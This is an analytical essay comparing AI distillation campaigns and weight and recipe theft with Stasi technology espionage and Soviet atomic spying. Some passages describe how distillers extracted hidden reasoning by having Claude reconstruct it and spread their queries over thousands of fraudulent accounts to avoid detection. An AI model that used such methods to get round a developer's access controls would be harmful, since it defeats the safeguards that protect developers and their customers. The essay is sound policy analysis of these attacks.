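Suppose a problem takes twelve steps and the rival's model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. It solves the whole problem 28 per cent of the time. Reasoning traces give the model an example of every step to train on. If that training raises its success rate per step to 97 per cent, it solves the whole problem 69 per cent of the time.

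Many American developers therefore hide the reasoning traces. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. Such a reconstruction may differ from the original reasoning and probably leaves out the wrong turns, but it can still be a useful worked example. Townsend's *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (October 2026) reported that the security firm Xint had found a flaw in OpenAI's systems that let researchers move reasoning traces between models, which could make distillation cheaper.

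### What the developers reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three wanted to copy Claude's reasoning, programming or use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude write harmless replies to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek used these replies to train its own models to avoid censored topics.

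Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and that data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. It caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

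Freifeld (2026) reported a larger, later case in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic told two US senators in a letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day per account, which is no more than a busy programmer might need. A developer that looked at each account separately could easily miss the pattern.

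Google reported an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Google did not say who was responsible. OpenAI described a "maturing ecosystem" of Chinese distillation that adapted to its defences.

The number of exchanges is a crude measure of what a rival gained. CNAS cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. It compares this with another estimate, that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for the imitation stage of training its R1 model. Even a third of Lambert's total would be 8 to 21 times that amount, which is less than the "orders of magnitude" CNAS describes. The companies' shares were also very unequal. At Lambert's average number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contained between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than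 R1's imitation data. DeepSeek may have collected much more without Anthropic noticing.

### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI took up the accusations in a joint advisory. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses six firms of extracting billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. For Z.AI, the table also draws on SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

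| Firm | American models it allegedly distilled | What it wanted to build or improve | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | R1 and V3 | Late 2024 to mid-2025 |
| Moonshot AI | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Kimi K2 and K3 | Since mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT | Qwen | Late 2025 |
| MiniMax | Claude, Gemini | M2 | Late 2025 |
| StepFun | Claude, GPT | Step 4 | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
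| Z.AI | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Step-by-step reasoning | By mid-2026 |

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. They also dispute DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

As evidence, the agencies describe groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, thousands to millions of queries on a single topic, and systems that switched to another route when a developer blocked one. Readers cannot check the traffic behind these descriptions. Some of the evidence matches Anthropic's report from February, including MiniMax's switch to a new model within 24 hours, so the agencies and Anthropic are not entirely independent sources.

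The advisory also contains at least one mistake. Its list of models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, while R1 had come out in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the claim can't be right as written. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These problems don't refute the main accusation, which the developers' own records support, but they are a reason to treat the details with caution.

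The agencies write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that this is an inference and that the agencies present no direct evidence that the state directed them. At the HVA, by contrast, state officers ran the sources and numbered the requests.

They also advise developers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, for example by making the reasoning shallower. Automatic tests would catch a wrong answer but probably not a shallow one. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that every false alarm would give an ordinary customer worse answers, with no way to know.

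### What the firms and China's government replied

None of the six firms responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. DeepSeek had earlier said that it trained V3 on ordinary web data and had not intentionally used data generated by OpenAI's models, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. That statement leaves open unintentional use, since the web is full of ChatGPT's answers, and it doesn't cover Claude.

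China's Foreign Ministry urged the United States not to make "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Ministry of Commerce responded in more detail on 9 September in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It said the allegations had no basis in fact or law and called distillation a normal, neutral technique that American companies also use. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

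In July the ministry had also argued, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 supports this argument only in part. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 five weeks later, on 16 July. Fable 5 was unavailable for part of that time because Anthropic disabled it after the US government restricted it on 12 June. The main stage of training a large model takes months, so Fable 5's answers cannot have contributed much to that stage of K3's training. But five weeks is long enough to collect answers and use them in the last stages of training, when distilled answers help most.

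### What transfers well and what does not

In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek reported an experiment on its own models. It trained smaller models on about 800,000 filtered examples from R1, most of which included the full reasoning. It also trained one of the same starting models, with 32 billion weights, by reinforcement learning without R1's answers. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

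| Model | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 65.9 | 71.5 |
| 32-billion-weight model trained on R1's answers | 72.6 | 57.2 | 62.1 |
| 32-billion-weight model trained by reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 40.2 | 55.0 |
| 1.5-billion-weight model trained on R1's answers | 28.9 | 16.9 | 33.8 |

Distillation closed 78 per cent of the gap between the reinforcement-learning model and R1 in mathematics, 66 per cent in programming and 43 per cent in science. The science questions require more factual knowledge. A method for solving equations appears in thousands of answers, so a student model trains on it many times, but an obscure fact about a protein may appear in only one answer or none. The smallest model did badly at everything, although it had the same teacher.

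R1 has about twenty times as many weights as the 32-billion-weight student, which must account for part of the remaining gap. A rival that trains a model as large as the one it copies might get closer. But DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning, which outsiders usually cannot get from a closed model.

Recent Chinese models show a similar pattern. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 completed 34.5 per cent of the tasks on the company's own programming benchmark, against 29.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Z.AI allegedly distilled. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model answered only 34 per cent of questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge, well below other leading models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that the model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, was weaker in cybersecurity than both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest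 Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Moonshot conceded a "noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the best American models. User experience is hard to test automatically, so a company would also find it hard to filter for.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than DeepSeek's experiment. CNAS notes that Chinese developers may have focused their limited resources on programming because it is useful, which would produce the same pattern without distillation.

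A copied model often lacks the original's safeguards. A company that wants working answers has no reason to keep refusals in its training data, and Anthropic expects illicitly distilled models to lack many of its protections.

### The copier's own contribution

A model trained on another model's answers can still overtake it, because it can be trained further by reinforcement learning, which does not need a teacher to supply the solution. If Z.AI's programming results are right, GLM-5.3 has already overtaken one of the models it allegedly learned from at programming. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us", but this would be nearly true only of a company that did nothing but imitate.

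Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an article in an AI newsletter, argues that a company cannot simply distil reinforcement learning environments, the infrastructure to run them, or the algorithms that combine them. This is right about infrastructure and algorithms but less convincing about environments, because Anthropic says that distillers also use Claude to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks, and DeepSeek used it for grading. A closed model can therefore supply part of what a copier needs for its own research.

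Measuring distillation's contribution directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data. CNAS argues instead that distillation must be worthwhile, because otherwise these companies would be making "a remarkable strategic error". The companies probably do find it worthwhile, but at the prices in the earlier example it would be worthwhile even if it improved their models only slightly. Their continued use of it therefore does not show that it is the core of their work.

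Some of the traffic may not have been for training. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax also used Claude Code for its own software development. This would help the company as it helps other customers, without transferring Claude's abilities to MiniMax's model.

CNAS says that China's industry for expert-written training data and reinforcement learning environments is less developed than that of the United States, and suggests that Chinese AI companies may rely on distillation instead. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, has said that the companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts". Their possible dependence on distillation resembles the crowding out that Glitz and Meyersson found in East German patents, but nobody has tested whether distillation caused the data industry's weakness or companies turned to it because the industry was already weak.

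### Theft, breach of contract or competition

The American accusers often call the copying theft. The companies used false identities to get something the developer had refused to sell them, then used it to compete with the developer at a fraction of its cost. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish such campaigns. But in a memorandum that month, the White House acknowledged that the copies do not match the originals' full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

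The law fits this description poorly. US copyright protects only works by human authors, so a developer probably has no copyright in its model's answers. Federal trade secret law forbids acquiring secrets through misrepresentation but permits reverse engineering. A distiller who uses false accounts arguably does both, and a court might also doubt that answers sold to millions of people are secret. It would be easier to argue that hidden reasoning traces are secret. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation.

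Breach of contract is the easiest case to make. The developers' terms prohibit this use of their models, and Anthropic's also exclude customers in China. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and a laboratory that bought its access from a reseller may have no agreement with Anthropic. Even if Anthropic won in an American court, it could have trouble collecting damages in China. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejects the terms and accuses American companies of abusing their market position to impose unfair regional restrictions.

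Those who see distillation as ordinary competition can point to American companies that do the same. Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune. It didn't need false accounts, however, because Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that critics also called Anthropic's complaint hypocritical. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that authors, artists and media companies are suing American AI developers for training on their work without permission. A developer that defends such training as fair learning has a weak case against someone who trains on answers it has sold.

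"Breach of contract" describes the known conduct best. Calling it theft treats the answers as the developer's property even after the developer has sold them, which current law hardly supports. Calling it ordinary competition leaves out the thousands of false accounts. Breaking into a system to copy hidden reasoning would be much closer to theft.

### Buying a product to take it apart

East Germany had no close equivalent to distillation. Its spies went after what Western companies kept secret or could not legally export, whereas an AI developer sells the answers that a rival uses to copy its model. The nearest parallel is buying a product to take it apart, as East German engineers did with the IBM 360. The false accounts and resellers also resemble the front companies through which the GDR bought embargoed machines.

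Once East German engineers had an IBM computer, they could examine the whole machine for years, whatever IBM did. A distiller never gets the model itself and learns only from the answers it has collected. The developer can close the distiller's accounts, hide more of the reasoning or degrade the replies. However, the distiller can ask the model another million questions and will probably get useful answers to most of them before the developer notices, whereas the engineers could put further questions to IBM or Siemens only by sending a spy.

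## How closed the target is: West German industry and AI developers

IBM refused to negotiate with East Germany, and Anthropic refuses to sell Claude's answers in China. However, any West German company could buy an IBM computer and open it up, whereas Anthropic's customers receive Claude's answers but not its weights.

### Open in the West, closed to the East

West German companies had secrets, such as the settings of a production line or the plans for an unreleased product, but they also made a great deal of technology public. From 1968 the patent office published applications 18 months after filing, and an applicant had to explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to repeat it. A West German patent had no force in the GDR unless its owner had also registered it there, so an East German factory could often copy the invention legally for its home market. Competitors could buy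 a finished product and take it apart. Engineers wrote for journals, spoke at conferences and took what they had learned to other companies.

Some of this openness extended to East Germany. Western companies exhibited at the Leipzig trade fair, and the GDR's Physical Society officially promoted exchange with foreign scientists. The HVA exploited both. Stasi-Mediathek's *Tatortuntersuchungsprotokoll zum Diebstahl von geheimen Unterlagen durch Werner Stiller* describes how Stiller, a physics student who became an informant in 1970, cultivated exhibitors at the fair. He then took a job at the society, which the HVA also used to approach Western scientists.

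The embargo and the shortage of Western currency were the main barriers that closed West German industry to the GDR. A published patent cost little more than the price of a copy. Embargoed computers were on ordinary sale in the West, so the GDR needed a smuggler and cash to get one. Toshiba's process for making memory chips was secret everywhere, and only someone with inside access could supply it. The literature on East German espionage treats all three as industrial espionage, but only the chip process was closed in the way an AI developer's weights are.

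The HVA was more secretive than most of its victims. *Die HV A und ihre Militärspionage* (Müller-Enbergs, 2021) reports that HVA officers had to share offices in pairs, partly out of mistrust, without knowing what the other was working on. Two sections could each run an informant inside the same Western organisation without either section head knowing about the other's informant. The service tightened these rules after defections, lost sources and deliveries of false information.

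### How much of the haul was public

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the Stasi's material was openly available. A researcher would have to read the documents to find out, and SIRA contains only descriptions of them. Some of the material must have been public, because Müller-Enbergs names patents, along with samples and processes, as the technology sector's main targets. "Froebel", the source at the embassy in Washington, could have collected much of his material openly, but his 5,344 items were less than 3 per cent of the total.

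The best available figures concern the Soviet Union, which also received material from the HVA. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), the Soviet military programme acquired 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware and about 100,000 documents a year. Western governments probably classified, embargoed or otherwise controlled about 76 per cent of the items that Soviet officials judged most significant for military research.

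At most 24 per cent of the best items were therefore public, and probably fewer, since a company's private papers could be secret without any government controlling them. But the 76 per cent includes embargoed machines that any Western customer could order, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense had a reason to overstate the figure because it was arguing for tighter controls. The public share of the whole haul was probably higher than that of the best items, because Soviet collectors also used commercial databases and attended scientific conferences. They used only about 20 per cent of the documents in military research.

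The Stasi's share of public material could have been higher, because its technology sector worked largely for civilian industry, where governments classified less. It could also have been lower, because the sector relied heavily on informants inside companies, who could supply more valuable material than journal articles. A fair guess is that a substantial minority of the items in SIRA were public and that most of the valuable ones were not.

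### An AI developer, layer by layer

AI developers guard their model weights most closely. They also keep the full training recipe secret, although employees who know parts of it may soon work for a competitor. They sell the models' answers, usually without the complete reasoning behind them. They still publish research, but have become much less willing to publish how they trained their best models.

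OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion weights), its layout, the amount of training data (300 billion tokens), the share of each of five data sources, and the learning rate. Meta was able to build a model of the same size for comparison and released it in 2022. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave none of these details, citing competition and safety. Google began disclosing less at about the same time. Its 2022 paper on PaLM reported that the model had 540 billion weights and was trained on 780 billion tokens, but its 2023 report on PaLM 2 withheld the model's size and the details of its architecture.

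A broader measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, shows a more recent decline. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed some of the questions and companies between those years, and the index dates only from 2023, so it cannot measure the whole decline since 2020. The drop from five basic facts to none better indicates what happened to training recipes.

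A Chinese AI researcher still has far more lawful access to the field than an East German engineer had to electronics. He can read the same papers as his American competitors, download open-weight models and question a new colleague who used to work in California. He cannot lawfully get what the leading developers have stopped publishing. That material is more secret than most of what the Stasi took, but it is a smaller fraction of what he needs to know.

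### West German counterintelligence and Werner Stiller

West Germany caught few of the HVA's technology informants while they were active, and its greatest success came from a defector. On 18 January 1979 Werner Stiller, a first lieutenant in the HVA's department for nuclear research, chemistry and biology, took secret papers from a department safe and crossed into West Berlin through a passage at Friedrichstraße station that the Stasi used for its own agents.

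Stiller had contacted the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, more than half a year earlier. Glocke (2002), in *Werner Stiller*, reports that his information led to the arrest of 17 informants and that the Stasi withdrew at least 15 others. Federal prosecutors opened more than a hundred investigations. Stiller's material, about 20,000 pages mostly on microfilm, gave Western services their first full view of how the technology sector worked. Glocke considers the case the HVA's worst defeat.

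One of those arrested was Gerhard Arnold, an engineer at IBM's West German subsidiary, whom Stiller called one of the secret fathers of East German data processing. A single arrest like his could do the GDR great harm, but the losses were less severe as a share of the network. In 1988 the HVA had 334 informants and contacts in West Germany for science and technology. If it had about as many in 1979, and all 32 of the people it lost worked in that field, it lost roughly a tenth of that network.

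The annual totals in SIRA, which Glitz and Meyersson chart in their draft, fell and then quickly recovered. The HVA logged 7,892 technical items in 1978, 6,740 in 1979 and 7,648 in 1980. By 1981 the total was 8,501, higher than before Stiller's defection. The total had already fallen by about 440 in 1977 and 700 in 1978, so part of the 1979 fall of about 1,150 would probably have happened without the defection. Every item also counts equally, including Arnold's software documents, so the loss in quality could have been worse and lasted longer than the totals suggest.

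The Stasi's counterintelligence officers, who were not part of the HVA, had almost caught him. Radio monitors noticed the coded messages the BND was sending him, and postal inspectors intercepted one of his letters, written in invisible ink. According to Glocke, he was a day and a half from discovery. Meanwhile, his superiors had described him as reliable. Most of the informants he had handled later told investigators that in his last months he had been distracted, hectic and very interested in money. Nobody seems to have put these observations together beforehand.

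West Germany also had traitors. In August 1985 Hans-Joachim Tiedge, who led the search for East German spies at the domestic intelligence service, defected to the GDR. The most complete exposure of the HVA's network came after the GDR had collapsed, and again from the East German side. Physics Today's *The Stasi spies in science* reports that the CIA bought the real names and code names of the HVA's agents for $75,000. From this material the historian Kristie Macrakis calculated that about 40 per cent of the HVA's sources in West German companies, research institutes and universities were stealing scientific and technical secrets. The rest presumably had other tasks, and a source who carried no secret documents would have been even harder for an employer to notice.

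### What an AI developer could detect

A West German company was unlikely to notice when an engineer photographed a drawing he was allowed to use. An AI developer's computers can record who opened a file, how much data left the network and which questions a customer asked. How much these records help to detect theft depends on the method the thief uses.

- Weights: the thief has to move something like two terabytes, which should stand out if the company limits and measures outgoing data. A skilled intruder may be able to disable the alarm or send the file out slowly among other traffic.
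- Recipe: logs can reveal bulk copying, as they eventually did with Linwei Ding at Google. They cannot reveal what an engineer tells a friend over dinner.
- Answers: the developer sees every question a distiller asks, but has to distinguish those questions from the questions of paying customers.

Even good monitoring produces many false alarms, because almost all the employees being monitored are honest. Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees, two of whom are passing on secrets. If its software flags 90 per cent of guilty employees and 1 per cent of innocent ones each month, it will flag about 32 people, of whom about 30 are innocent. Every month, the company needs investigators who can clear those 30 without driving them to another employer.

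A developer could also plant a different harmless error in each team's copy of a document and look for those errors in a rival's work. This works badly when the rival keeps its own recipe secret. The Stiller case and the sale of the agent lists suggest that the best source on a theft is often someone on the receiving side, but a company has fewer ways to recruit such people than an intelligence service does.

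### What secrecy costs its user

The HVA's compartments protected its informants but wasted effort. Two sections with sources in the same company could each risk an informant's arrest for the same document. Zatlin describes how Stasi officers also spent enormous time and resources establishing whether the smuggler Ronneberger was loyal, although he was one of their most productive agents. After Stiller's escape, the ministry searched intensively for its mistakes and, according to Stasi-Mediathek, became deeply uncertain.

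The economic historian Mark Harrison has used Soviet archives to study the burdens of secrecy. Glitz and Meyersson cite his findings that secrecy made the Soviet system less efficient in general, that officials spent a lot of work accounting for secret papers, and that the KGB's control over jobs kept talented people out of them. The accounting tended to grow because the registers of secret papers were also secret, so officials had to account for them too.

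One of Harrison's examples is the Soviet labour camps, which did business with ordinary suppliers and customers. In 1949 camp locations became so secret that managers could not lawfully give a supplier the camp's address. Camp chiefs and officials in Moscow spent months looking for a way to pay bills and receive goods without disclosing where the camps were, but they didn't find one.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense lists excessive secrecy among the reasons the Soviet Union kept needing Western technology, along with weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy and isolation from the West. If that is right, secrecy helped create the need for spies, whose deliveries then required more secrecy. The office was describing an adversary, and it did not estimate how much each cause contributed. But secrecy caused the same problem for East German engineers when they could not tell colleagues at other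 institutes what they had received.

Tight security should do far less harm at an AI company than in a police state, because the company's employees can complain or leave, but it would do harm in similar ways. The former White House official Brianna Rosen says that better protection would require developers to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and limit what employees can access. Mehta notes that these measures could slow the development and improvement of models.

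How much security controls slow AI development depends on how the work is organised. Suppose a team runs forty tests before a large training run, and each test has to wait half a working day for a second person's approval. If each test depends on the result of the one before, the team loses 20 working days, or about a month. If it can run ten tests at a time, it loses two days. Dividing the work into compartments can also waste computing power, because separate teams may unknowingly repeat each other's failed tests. If each test uses half a per cent of the computing power of the full run, repeating ten of them wastes 5 per cent.

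### The argument over stricter security

A developer that weighs only its own losses will probably spend too little on security. If a government or criminal group uses stolen weights to attack hospitals, the hospitals suffer most of the harm. This is a good argument for the legal requirements that Anne Neuberger wants. The loss is also permanent, since nobody can recall a copied file. The reviews in December 2026 rated the leading developers' security below the level needed to stop theft by states.

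Most researchers need to run experiments on a model but have no reason to copy its weights to a laptop, so a company can restrict copying with little disruption to their work. Restricting who may read code or discuss results is much more disruptive, because that is how researchers learn from one another.

Opponents of stricter security can point out that slowing research also shrinks a developer's lead. Suppose a theft would shorten the lead by three months, and new measures reduce the chance of a theft from 30 to 10 per cent a year. On average, the measures save 0.6 months of lead a year. If they also slow research by more than 5 per cent, the developer loses more lead than it saves. This calculation leaves out misuse, which could easily matter more than the lead if weights are stolen without their safeguards. A stolen recipe poses less immediate danger of misuse, so the possible slowdown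 matters more in that case.

Security rules can also drive away good people, as the KGB's did. Many AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, and a company that treated them all as suspects would lose some of its best staff to rivals. Tighter security would also make it harder for outside researchers to check a developer's safety claims. No amount of isolation prevents distillation or stops an engineer from legally taking his skills elsewhere.

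The case for strict isolation is therefore much stronger for weights than for the recipe. Weights are a few very large files that few people need to handle. To protect the recipe equally well, a company would have to limit conversation among the people trying to improve it.

### The Manhattan Project as a model for recipe theft

The American programme to build an atomic bomb in the Second World War was far more secret than West German industry. It published nothing about its weapons work during the war, sold no product and kept most of its workers ignorant of what they were making. Soviet intelligence still had several sources inside it. The most important, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, worked on the theory of the plutonium bomb at the Los Alamos laboratory. In June 1945 he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb.

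Los Alamos also had to choose between secrecy and speed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted scientists to know only what their own tasks required. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, insisted on regular meetings where they could discuss the whole problem, because he thought they would solve it faster. The meetings probably sped up the work, but a spy who attended could learn about more than his own task. Counterintelligence identified Fuchs only in 1949, from decoded Soviet messages, and he confessed in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet test.

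The Soviet Union had capable physicists, a large industry and a government that gave the bomb project almost unlimited priority. It mobilised hundreds of thousands of people, most of them in mining and construction. Even so, it did not test its copy of the American plutonium bomb until 29 August 1949, more than four years after receiving Fuchs's description. The Americans had taken less than three years from the start of the Manhattan Project to their first test.

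In *Stalin and the Bomb*, the historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. A committee of the US Congress had estimated at least 18 months in 1951. By Holloway's estimate, the Soviet Union would otherwise have tested its first bomb in 1950 or 1951. This is plausible because Soviet scientists tested their own design in 1951, which was lighter and nearly twice as powerful as the first bomb, although by then they had learned a good deal from building that copy of the American one.

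The spies may have saved less time, because the supply of uranium largely determined the project's pace. In 1945 Soviet teams found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, later said that this had saved about a year. That may be as much time as the spies saved, on the lower estimate. Soviet secrecy also limited the value of the stolen information. Kurchatov could show it to only a few colleagues, and others had to check or rediscover results without knowing that the answers were already in Moscow.

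The Soviet theft of the atomic bomb design is in several ways a better model for the theft of a training recipe than East German espionage is. The design was truly secret, and the Soviet Union could understand it but still needed scarce uranium, as a Chinese AI company would need advanced chips. The Soviet Union also soon improved on the design, which East German chip makers rarely managed with the designs they stole.

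The Soviet bomb differs from an AI model in how time and competition affect its value. The American design of 1945 was just as destructive in 1949, and the Soviet bomb did not have to be cheaper or better than the American one. An AI recipe that took four years to carry out would be worthless to a company trying to sell its models. For commercial use, the East German memory chip is the better guide. The bomb is more relevant if a government wants one ability, such as breaking into a certain kind of network, and does not mind that others already have it. Even then, theft would probably save only months, because a capable rival in AI starts much closer to the leaders than the Soviet Union did in 1945.

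### The Stasi's case and the three AI routes

The table describes typical cases. "Months" assumes that AI keeps improving at roughly its pace in 2026.

| | HVA technology espionage | Stolen weights | Leaked training recipe | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of the target | Mixed: much was public or on sale in the West but embargoed | Very high | High, but staff can leave with parts of it | Low: answers are on sale, reasoning is mostly hidden |
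| Completeness of what is taken | Usually partial, sometimes a whole machine | Complete working model, without the method | Usually partial | Some of the model's abilities |
| What the recipient needs | Factories, pure materials, skilled engineers | Chips and people to operate them | Many chips, data, skilled researchers | A good model of its own, chips, many accounts |
| Speed of ageing | Years for compatible computers, faster for memory chips | Months | Months for most of the lead, years for some methods | Months, with new answers needed for each new model |
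| Chance of detection | Low, and mostly through defectors | Good for crude copying, uncertain against a state | Fair for copied files, very low for conversation | High for large campaigns, often after the answers are gone |
| Harm to the victim | No clear effect on West German productivity | Possibly severe, including misuse by third parties | Loss of part of the lead | Cheaper competition, partly offset by payment for the answers |
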